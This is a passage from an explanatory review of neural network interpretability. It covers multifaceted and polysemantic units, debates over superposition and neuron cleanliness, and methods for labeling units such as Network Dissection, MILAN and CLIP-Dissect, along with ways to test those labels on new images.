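The searches all maximize the same activation and differ only in where they start. For an inner unit, the researchers replaced the class photographs with the 1,000 validation images that activated the unit most, or with patches of those images, and compared activations in the unit's layer.

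For "bell pepper", the method produced images of one red pepper on white, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. For "grocery store", it produced images of storefronts and rows of produce. The network assigned higher confidence to "custard apple" or "fig" than to "grocery store" for some of the produce images. These images may still represent the class well, because many of the training photographs for "grocery store" also show little except rows of one kind of fruit.

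A facet in a generated image could have come from the starting photographs instead of the unit, but the searches did not always stay near their starting points. One cluster of images that strongly activated the ostrich unit consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, yet a search that started from the average of that cluster still produced ostriches. So when a search keeps the facet it started from, that is some evidence that the unit responds to that facet.

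The evidence is weaker when a facet disappears. For example, searches that started from stuffed peppers produced whole peppers. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with bell peppers. But the search could also have moved toward whole peppers even if the unit responds to both, because the two share many details and whole peppers are more common.

The number of facets is also uncertain because the researchers set the number of clusters by hand. Ten clusters will split some facets of a unit that has three and merge some facets of a unit that has twenty. Nguyen and colleagues saw no clear facets in the first two layers and increasingly different ones from the third layer onward. They had picked these examples by hand to show variety, so they don't establish how many facets a typical unit has.

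### Something underwater

The image generated for one unit in AlexNet's sixth layer looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The unit could have several facets, several unrelated preferences, or a single preference that is hard to recognize. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might respond to "something underwater."

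They then examined clusters from the top 1,000 images and also found bells, human faces and trucks. Searches that started from faces or vehicles still ended with something like a turtle wearing goggles. A relevance map, which marks the parts of a photograph that contributed to the activation, highlighted the outlines of turtles, heads, bells and wheels. The unit might therefore respond to a rounded outline that vaguely resembles goggles. It might also be one of many units that represent something only together. The researchers concluded they didn't know what the unit detects.

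Some of these interpretations could have been tested with new photographs. A coral reef with no rounded outlines should activate a unit for underwater scenes, and a bicycle wheel against a white wall should activate a unit for rounded outlines. A truck with its wheels hidden would show whether trucks activate the unit for some reason other than their wheels.

### Grouping examples by appearance or by cause

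Without generating any images, researchers can also sort dataset examples into groups and show nine photographs from each group instead of the top nine overall, which keeps one facet from filling every place. Görgün and colleagues divided 1,000 image patches into clusters and also used VITAL to generate images for units that seemed to respond to several things.

Grouping pictures by appearance can be misleading when different-looking pictures activate a unit for the same reason. Bells and trucks would go in separate groups even if the underwater unit responded to a rounded outline in both. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) instead groups a unit's top examples by the lower-level units that contributed to its activation. If the same outline detectors activated the unit for both bells and trucks, this method should put them together. On ResNet models, it produced more interpretable groups than methods based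 on activations, as measured with other AI models.

*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a related approach for language models. It groups the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and has AI agents write a separate explanation for each group.

### Unrelated preferences

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show one that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. A single generated image is especially likely to mislead for such a unit because it may show only the faces, or mix faces and cars into something that looks like neither. The photographs that activate the unit most would show both subjects if they activated it about equally, but not if one was consistently stronger.

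Whether a unit's preferences count as facets of one concept or as unrelated depends partly on which concepts people already have. Storefronts and rows of artichokes look nothing alike, but people group them together because they know what a grocery store is. Someone who had never seen a grocery store might call a unit that responds to both polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where seemingly unrelated responses may have something in common that becomes apparent only when researchers study what the network computes.

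### How common are polysemantic units?

For several years, most researchers thought polysemantic neurons were very common. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

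The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for everything it needs to represent uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts that don't interfere with each other. If so, the concepts that share a neuron reveal little about its role. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the mixed concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of this evidence. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as two separate "poles." Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

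Cammarata also reexamined an influential example that Cammarata and Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A unit for cars was connected to several units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The two researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the dog units so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit does, and knows of no other published example. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a version with an improved design and the same size and training data.

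Cammarata thinks much of the apparent polysemanticity that remains comes from neurons whose roles have expanded step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last kinds of text would probably call them unrelated.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, similar idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. But this is a weaker standard than having one job, since a neuron with several related jobs would also meet it.

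### Positive and negative activations

Counting poles instead of neurons makes a large difference. Suppose that 90 percent of poles have one main job and that the two poles of a neuron are independent. Then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. Many neurons could therefore still be polysemantic in the older sense, even if the 90 percent figure is correct.

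There are good reasons to separate the signs in modern language models. In a common design called SwiGLU, each neuron calculates two numbers from its input, a gate $g$ and a second number $u$, and combines them:

$$a = u \cdot \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed list of numbers, $w$, to the model's running internal state. If $a$ is negative, it adds the opposite of $w$, so a strong negative activation can affect the model as much as a strong positive one:

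| Gate $g$ | Second number $u$ | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

A list of the texts with the highest activations would show only the positive pole of this neuron. If a researcher ranked texts by absolute activation, the list would mix both poles, and the neuron could easily look polysemantic. Separate lists for positive and negative activations avoid both problems.

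Even two lists may not be enough, because each sign can arise in two ways. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. Their tool, GLUScope, shows text examples for each combination and reports how often it occurs.

The issue is different for networks like InceptionV1, whose neurons replace negative values with zero. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found that negative values before this step are often interpretable. But later layers receive zero for all of them, so a clear theme among the least activating photographs doesn't mean that the network uses it.

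### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it measures something else. The "John" neuron adds the same word for texts about the Gospel and the password-cracking program, even though those texts look unrelated. It does so through negative activations, so a list of its highest activations would miss this role.

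Cammarata describes a similar problem with the Titanic neuron. It seemed to have several unrelated functions because the analysis tool used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Dataset examples can therefore make neurons in language models look more polysemantic than they are, especially if each excerpt ends at the word where the neuron is active. Including the next few words in each excerpt might make the common theme obvious.

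Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to activate and how later neurons used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

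Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. This supports the use of neurons, because a researcher needs to consider relatively few of them to explain a result, but each one could still respond to several things.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect neurons to be more meaningful than arbitrary directions. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but not to combinations of neurons. The "neurons" in the BERT study were positions in the internal state that layers pass on, and the network applies no such function to them. Even so, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar response patterns recur at individual positions in separately trained models, so these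 positions may be less arbitrary than the theory predicts.

### Objections to the new results

In a post, testingthewaters asked whether the recent results would hold for unusual text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested another part of the argument, the claim that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment.

Tigges and colleagues had measured a 2.9 percent rise in prediction error in one model. The new study used that rise as its limit and counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest models in the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

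Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 percent of neuron activations, but this figure left out some neurons that are always in use. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. They left the shared expert untouched, and including it raised the share of active neurons kept under their rule to about 18 percent.

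The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron receives only the tokens sent to its expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective only on those tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by k-means instead of by the router, the neurons appeared nearly as selective, which suggests that much of this selectivity came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

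These measurements don't show how many roles a neuron has, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if each had a single clear role. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent claim separately by labeling neurons.

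## Choosing a label

A researcher can study one unit from its pictures alone, but searching or comparing thousands of units requires turning each unit's pictures into words. This means deciding whether a person or a program writes the label, which words it may use, how specific it should be, and whether one label is enough. Two labelers who see the same pictures can make these choices differently and give the unit conflicting labels.

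### What a label commits the labeler to

Suppose the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show brown dogs facing the camera. "Dog", "dog head" and "brown fur" all fit, but they make different predictions about new photographs:

| Label | Should activate the unit strongly | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | A white poodle seen from behind | A brown bear |
| Dog head | A white poodle's face | A white poodle seen from behind |
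| Brown fur | A brown bear | A white poodle's face |

The last column matters because a label also implies that the unit doesn't respond strongly to other things. If the unit responded equally to dogs and bears, every photograph of a dog would seem to confirm the label "dog", and a researcher would find the error only by testing the unit on photographs of bears.

A broad label fits more of the pictures that strongly activate a unit, but it can also fit many that don't. ImageNet's validation set contains 6,000 photographs of dogs. Suppose that all 500 photographs above a unit's 99th percentile show dogs. "Dog" fits all 500, but only 8 percent of the dog photographs in the dataset activate the unit that strongly. A narrower label might do better. For one unit of a vision transformer, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* gives the label "short dense coat", where older systems gave coarse labels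 such as "dog". The newer label excludes some dogs, but it would also fit a horse.

For some units, no single noun is an accurate label. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. "Grass" is too broad a label for this unit, and "animal" is wrong because the unit isn't active on the animals themselves.

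How specific a label should be also depends on its purpose. "Dog" is good enough for counting how many units respond to animals, but not for finding out whether a classifier recognizes dogs by their fur.

### How well people agree

Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked 333 people to decide whether the generated images in a panel had an object in common and, if so, to name it. Each panel showed 100 images for one unit from two hidden layers or the output layer of AlexNet. The researchers divided the 3,299 panels into 64 lists of about 50 and gave each person one list, so five or six people judged every unit.

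People agreed that the images showed an object for most output units but for only a small share of hidden units. Hidden units are the ones that need labels, since each output unit already has a class name. The study was about objects, so people might have agreed more often about textures or shapes. Naming tests of newer generators, such as VITAL's, have covered only output classes, so they don't show whether clearer images would help with hidden units.

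Gale and colleagues also counted agreement loosely. When some people labeled a unit "apples" and others "green peppers", the researchers treated these as the same answer, and they grouped "beer", "glass" and "drink" too. This is reasonable for judging whether people saw roughly the same kind of object, but "apples" and "green peppers" imply different responses to a photograph of red apples.

People agree more when they only have to judge a label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues used human labels for the units of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Three people had written phrases for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. The researchers kept the most common phrase when the writers agreed, and otherwise the phrase whose writer was most confident. Other people then voted on whether that phrase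 described most of the patches. Between 76 and 91 percent of the votes were positive, depending on the layer, with the highest rate in the fifth and last convolutional layer, where many units respond to objects. In the first layer, only 68 percent of votes on texture labels were positive.

These percentages leave out units for which no phrase had seemed valid in an earlier check, including 39 of 96 in the first layer and 62 of 256 in the fifth. Voters may also accept a label they wouldn't have written themselves. Someone who would have called a unit "dog" may accept "brown fur" if the dogs in the patches are brown.

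Hernandez and colleagues collected a much larger set of labels, covering 20,000 units in seven vision networks. For each unit, three people saw the 15 photographs that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and each wrote one sentence summarizing what the regions showed. The researchers compared the three people's sentences using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure similarity in meaning and gives identical sentences a score of 1. The average for each network was between 0.17 and 0.27.

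Some of this disagreement is only about wording. For one unit, two people wrote "the legs of animals" and "legs of birds and animals". Other descriptions would lead to different predictions about what activates the unit. Three people described another unit as "brown snakes", "long, thin objects" and "chains, poles and animals". For a unit in AlexNet, the descriptions were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". A comb fits the second of these, and the spokes of a bicycle wheel fit the third.

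Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that these human descriptions can be a poor guide to which labels are best. They gave every unit the same label, "depictions", and it matched the descriptions better than the labels from any system they tested. They suspect the cause is noise and disagreement among the annotators. A word vague enough to be somewhat similar to every description can score higher than a specific label that matches one person's description and contradicts the other two.

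### Choosing from a fixed list

A program that chooses each unit's label from a fixed list avoids differences in wording. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) built such a list by combining several datasets in which most images have a label for every pixel. The list has 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

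The method, also called Network Dissection, has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure how much the marked pixels overlap with the pixels that have that label.
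5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels for unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with label $c$. The numerator counts pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one of them. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

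For example, take a very small dataset with 200,000 pixels in total, of which the unit marks 1,000:

| Concept | Pixels with the label | Also marked by the unit | In at least one set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2,000 | 700 | 2,300 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 6,000 | 950 | 6,050 | 0.16 |
| Brown | 20,000 | 900 | 20,100 | 0.045 |

All three scores pass the cutoff, and the unit gets the label "head". This label also covers the heads of cats and people, because the list merges them with dogs' heads, just as it merges cats' legs with other legs. The best description may be "dog head", but the program can't combine two labels.

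"Head" scores highest even though more of the marked pixels are labeled "dog" or "brown", because the score is lower for concepts that cover much more area than the unit marks. Even if all 1,000 marked pixels had been brown, "brown" would have scored only 0.05. Since the unit always marks about 0.5 percent of the pixels, a color that covers more than 12.5 percent of them can't score above 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04. The formula therefore partly determines how specific the label will be.

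If "head" were missing from the list, the program would label this unit "dog". The score of 0.16 would still be four times the cutoff, and nothing would indicate that a better label existed. If no label on the list matched the unit well enough, it would fail the cutoff and count as uninterpretable, even if a person could label it at a glance. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also show a unit that a person had labeled "horizontal lines" and the program labeled "crosswalk", perhaps the nearest available concept. The same problem may explain why an automated method matched InceptionV1's detector for left-pointing whiskers to cats.

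People accepted the program's labels less often than human ones. In the study with yes-or-no votes, 37 percent of the votes on the program's labels were positive in the first layer and 71 percent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 percent for human labels. A score of 0.04 is also a low threshold, yet *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units pass it, even in ResNet, which had more matches than the other networks. The paper adds that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to represent that concept.

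Network Dissection has an important advantage over looking at top examples because it scores a label on the whole dataset. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of those units, the number of different concepts the program could match fell by 80 percent. For one mixture, the top image patches consistently showed heads, but its score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. In the BERT study, by contrast, people who saw only the top ten sentences found patterns for random mixtures as often as for neurons. The networks are very different, but both results suggest that a theme among the top examples is weak support for a label.

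CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, uses CLIP to score how well every photograph in a dataset matches every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP-Dissect then chooses the word whose scores are most similar to the unit's activations across the photographs. The list is easy to extend because the method doesn't need labeled pixels, but the original method ignores where in each photograph the unit is active. A single word also can't describe a unit that responds to grass near animals.

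### Writing descriptions from photographs

Hernandez and colleagues collected their human descriptions to train MILAN, a system that writes phrases instead of choosing from a list. MILAN starts from the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked. A captioning model estimates the probability $p(d \mid E)$ that a person would give description $d$ for these examples $E$. Choosing the most probable description would favor common phrases that fit many units, so MILAN also estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the description for any unit at all. It then chooses the description with the highest value of:

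$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the system favors unusual descriptions. Suppose that people would write "dog" for these photographs with probability 0.30 and for a typical unit with probability 0.05. For "brown fur", the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.002. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 1.8 for "dog" and 3.9 for "brown fur", so the system chooses the more specific label. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value the researchers used, the scores are −0.6 and −1.1, so it chooses "dog". They chose a low value because a high one discourages common words such as "the" and produces awkward phrases. A setting chosen to keep labels grammatical can therefore also affect how specific they are.

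On networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions had BERTScores of 0.31 to 0.38 against human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection's. MILAN's scores are higher than those for agreement between people, but this doesn't mean that it labels units better than people do, because a fairly general phrase can be close to several different descriptions, as "depictions" was. MILAN also had trouble with things absent from its training data, and once described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

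Newer systems avoid this training by using general-purpose models. In Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect, one model captions each of the top photographs, and a language model summarizes what most of the captions have in common. The language model generates five candidate labels of up to five words each, and the system picks one by testing them on new images.

The system captions both whole photographs and close crops of the active regions, because either can mislead. For one unit, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole photographs suggested "aquatic". If the unit responds only to the color, "blue" is correct and "aquatic" describes something that merely appears with it. Bai and colleagues treat "aquatic" as the better label, but the pictures alone can't show which is right.

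The researchers also asked people to rate labels from four systems for 800 units of ResNet-50, on a scale from 1 to 5. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. The raters saw only each unit's top ten photographs, so their ratings measure how well a label fits those photographs, not how well it predicts the unit's other responses. Ranking the photographs by average activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, may also have favored some systems. The researchers acknowledge that ranking by highest activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

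A label can also describe a unit's top photographs well but be useless for understanding the network. Bai and colleagues labeled the units of a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images, using a mixture of satellite images and ordinary photographs. About 42 percent of the units in its last block received labels related to fishing. When the researchers removed all these units, the network's accuracy stayed exactly the same for every class. A captioning system can therefore produce a label for a unit that the network doesn't use.

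### Describing neurons in monkeys

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar method to macaque neurons. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. Because a monkey can't view a million photographs, the researchers used "digital twins", networks trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response. They left out neurons that the twins predicted poorly, including almost half of those recorded in V4.

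The twin predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest, in enough detail for someone to recreate each picture. It then compared the captions and described what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.

The researchers used captions because models that process images have difficulty comparing many of them at once, especially when the common feature is something like the angle of a line. Language models are better at finding what many texts have in common. But details missing from the captions can't contribute to the description. To check how much information was lost, the researchers measured how similar the neurons were to one another, using either the photographs or the captions. In V4, similarities based on the photographs matched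 those based on neural activity better (correlation 0.52) than those based on the captions did (0.36).

The prompt also determined how specific the descriptions were. It called for concrete visual terms instead of categories, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" rather than "a tool". For a neuron whose top photographs all contain eyes, the description might be of a dark, glossy ball with a bright highlight. That would also cover a shiny black button, which the label "eye" would exclude. The prompt also included questions about what could vary without weakening the response, how large the feature should be, and where it should appear. Lad's group developed the prompt by trial and error on a few neurons and didn't test how much other prompts would have changed the results.

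The photographs with the lowest responses can show what suppresses a neuron only if the neuron fires even without a preferred stimulus. A neuron that normally doesn't fire can't fire any less, so its lowest-ranked photographs are largely arbitrary. The researchers therefore described what suppresses the neuron in only 166 of 205 cases in V4 and 343 of 438 in V1.

To check the descriptions, they generated pictures from them with a text-to-image model and searched for the rotation, size and position of each picture that gave the strongest predicted response. For 96.1 percent of the neurons in each area, the best picture had a higher predicted response than 95 percent of the photographs. Random photographs reached this level for fewer than 9 percent of neurons after the same search. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked about as well in V4 (97.6 percent) but much worse in V1 (56.6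 percent). The researchers suggest that words may be too coarse for features such as exact angles and stripe widths.

This is good evidence that the descriptions contain something relevant to each neuron, at least as the twin models it, but weaker evidence that they are specific enough, because only the best picture counted. A description as broad as "dog" could pass the test for a neuron that responds to curly brown fur if one of the pictures happened to show a curly brown dog.

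### Turning generated images into words

All of the systems so far use dataset examples, partly because captioning models and CLIP learned from ordinary images and would probably struggle with the repeated fragments and odd colors of many generated images. But dataset examples also show backgrounds and other objects that appear alongside whatever the unit responds to, and a captioning model will describe those too.

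*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses generated images to avoid this problem. Its system, TEXTER, explains why a classifier made a particular prediction, so it describes several units together instead of labeling each one. In one example, the classifier correctly recognizes a cat in a photograph that also shows cushions. An earlier method that describes the whole photograph explains the prediction with "cushions", while TEXTER gives "whisker spots".

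TEXTER first finds the six units that contributed most to the prediction and uses MACO to generate an image that activates all of them. It runs this image through the classifier and converts the classifier's final features into CLIP's format. It then chooses the closest matches from about 130 descriptions. A language model given only the predicted class writes 100 of these, and a model that can see the photograph writes the other 30.

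The generated image can leave out the cushions if they don't activate the six units. But the explanation still has to come from a list written for the predicted class. "Whisker spots" is an obvious entry for a cat. If a classifier recognized cats by a faint pattern that neither model had listed, TEXTER would return the closest description on the list, as Network Dissection would.

TEXTER learns the conversion to CLIP's format from photographs but applies it to generated images, which adds another uncertainty. Geirhos and colleagues found that a classifier processes the two kinds of image very differently in most of its layers. The processing was more similar near the output, where TEXTER takes its features, so the problem may be smaller for TEXTER.

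### One label or several

A single label cannot fully describe a unit that responds to unrelated things. In one error, MILAN's description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Network Dissection reports only the highest-scoring concept, even when several pass its cutoff, as in the example with "head", "dog" and "brown".

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* allows a unit to have several labels. It crops the unit's top 20 photographs to the active regions and sorts the crops into groups of similar images, choosing the number of groups automatically. It then gives each group the two concepts from a fixed list that match it best according to CLIP. For the unit that responds to dogs and cupcakes, this would probably produce one group of dogs and one of cupcakes.

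Allowing more labels makes it easier to fit the pictures, but it can also make a simple unit look complicated. Pictures that look different may get separate labels even when they activate the unit for the same reason. Grouping also can't recover anything missing from the top 20, such as the cupcakes if dog faces fill every place.

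## Testing the label on new inputs

A label predicts which new images a unit will fire on. A unit fires when its activation exceeds some cutoff, such as the level that only 1 percent of images reach.

Two numbers show how well the prediction holds. If $A$ is the set of images on which the unit fires and $L$ is the set of images that the label fits, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}$$

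Precision is low when the label fits many images that don't activate the unit, and recall is low when many images activate the unit but don't fit the label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that some papers swap the two names because they treat the unit as a detector for the label, rather than the label as a prediction about the unit.

Take an invented case. A researcher runs 10,000 photographs through a network, one unit fires on 100 of them, and the top nine all show long-haired brown dogs. The researcher considers two labels:

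| Label | Photographs it fits | Of these, unit fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 900 | 80 | 9% | 80% |
| Long brown fur | 120 | 70 | 58% | 70% |

Both labels fit all nine top photographs, so the researcher can't use those to choose between them. Showing raters all 100 active photographs wouldn't help either, because it would measure only recall. "Dog" has the higher recall of the two labels, but "animal" might have higher recall still, and "photograph" would have a recall of 100 percent. The labels differ on the 820 photographs of dogs that don't activate the unit.

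A common way to combine the two numbers is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap L|}{|A| + |L|}$$

The F1 score is 0.16 for "dog" and 0.64 for "long brown fur". Intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection, always ranks labels in the same order as F1.

### Curve detectors, tested by hand

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) labels ten units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer as curve detectors, each responding to curves at its own orientation. Most of the paper's work with photographs uses one of these, unit 379. Many of the images that activated this unit most showed clocks, so a researcher who saw only the top examples might have called it a clock detector.

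Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into four groups without seeing the unit's activations. The patches were a random sample with equal numbers from each part of the activation range. The groups were curves at the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, patches with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The groups matched the activations well. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, and the most negative activations came from curves at opposing orientations.

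The researchers estimated how much each level of activation contributes to the unit's average output by multiplying the level by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of that average. The researchers did not report precision and recall for the whole dataset, where recall would mostly measure sorting mistakes. The unit fires on only 11 percent of patches, usually weakly, and strong activations are rarer by orders of magnitude. Even a low rate of mistakes among the many patches with little or no activation would therefore produce more apparent curves than the strongly activating patches contain.

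That leaves 45 percent for patches in the other groups. The researchers attribute this to sorting errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They mapped which parts of such patches had contributed to the activation and found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and no longer trusted faint ones. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers already knew that the unit had fired, so their second look was not blind.

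Drawn images avoid the problem because the researcher knows what each one contains. The team drew curves of every orientation and many radii, and some of them activated the curve units up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the color of the curves or filling them in made little difference. In a separate test with natural images, the team plotted each unit's response against orientation. Each unit's response had a single peak, and as the orientation changed, one unit stopped firing and the next one started.

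The team also tested whether the units respond to any shape with an edge at the right angle, by drawing corners and gradually rounding them. A corner activated a unit somewhat when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. "Curve" therefore predicts the responses better than "edge" does, although straight edges still have some effect. The team also found a weakness with the drawings that they would have missed with photographs, which is that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

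In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to detect curves. Its units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do. Rebuilding a unit this way is a demanding test of a label because it requires a complete enough account of how the unit works. But few units respond to anything as easy to draw as a curve.

### Making test pictures from the label

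For most labels, a text-to-image model can do the drawing. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) built an automated test on this idea, which they call *CoSy*:

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and make about 50 pictures.
2. Record the unit's activations for these pictures and for a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Calculate how far apart the two sets of activations are.

These test pictures differ from the images made by gradient ascent, because the unit plays no part in making them. CoSy uses two scores. With activations $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the test pictures and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the controls, they are:

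$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}$$

AUC is the chance that a random test picture activates the unit more than a random control picture does, so a useless label gets about 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the gap between the unit's average activations on test and control pictures, divided by $s_a$, the standard deviation of the control activations.

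Kopf and colleagues first tried the scores on output units, whose correct labels are known. Across four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for the correct class names and 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. The scores can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, which is easier than distinguishing "long brown fur" from "dog".

They then scored labels from three systems for units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels had average AUCs of 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which picks labels from the names of a dataset's classes, had averages of 0.73 to 0.96, but it had an advantage because it chooses the label with the highest AUC on real photographs. MILAN's averages were only 0.44 to 0.65. Some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are nearly impossible to draw, so a low score may reflect the text-to-image model's difficulty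 as well as a bad label. All the systems did worse in earlier layers, where units respond to things that are hard to put into words. Researchers still use the test to compare labeling systems, as in *LINE* (2026).

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses a similar test to reject labels. Its program generates pictures from each candidate label and calculates the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of real photographs do. For unit 162 of a ResNet-18, the photographs that activated it most suggested the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so the program kept only the second label.

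For ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86 percent, compared with 45 to 58 percent for labels from earlier systems. Much of this lead arises because the program discards every label with a below-average rate before calculating the average, so it selects and scores labels by the same measure. Without this step the average was 73 percent, which is a fairer figure to compare. That figure may still overstate the program's lead, because the program also skips units that have no clear preference.

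Both tests assume that a network responds to a picture from a text-to-image model as it would to a photograph. Kopf and colleagues found that output units responded slightly more strongly to such pictures than to photographs of the same class, and that the two sets of responses overlapped heavily. This supports the assumption for output units, but comparing activations layer by layer would be a stronger test. The assumption is also less reliable for unusual kinds of image. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reports an average activation rate of 75 percent for a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84 percent for one trained on ordinary scenes. The pictures made from the satellite network's labels looked little like real aerial views.

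### An agent that runs experiments

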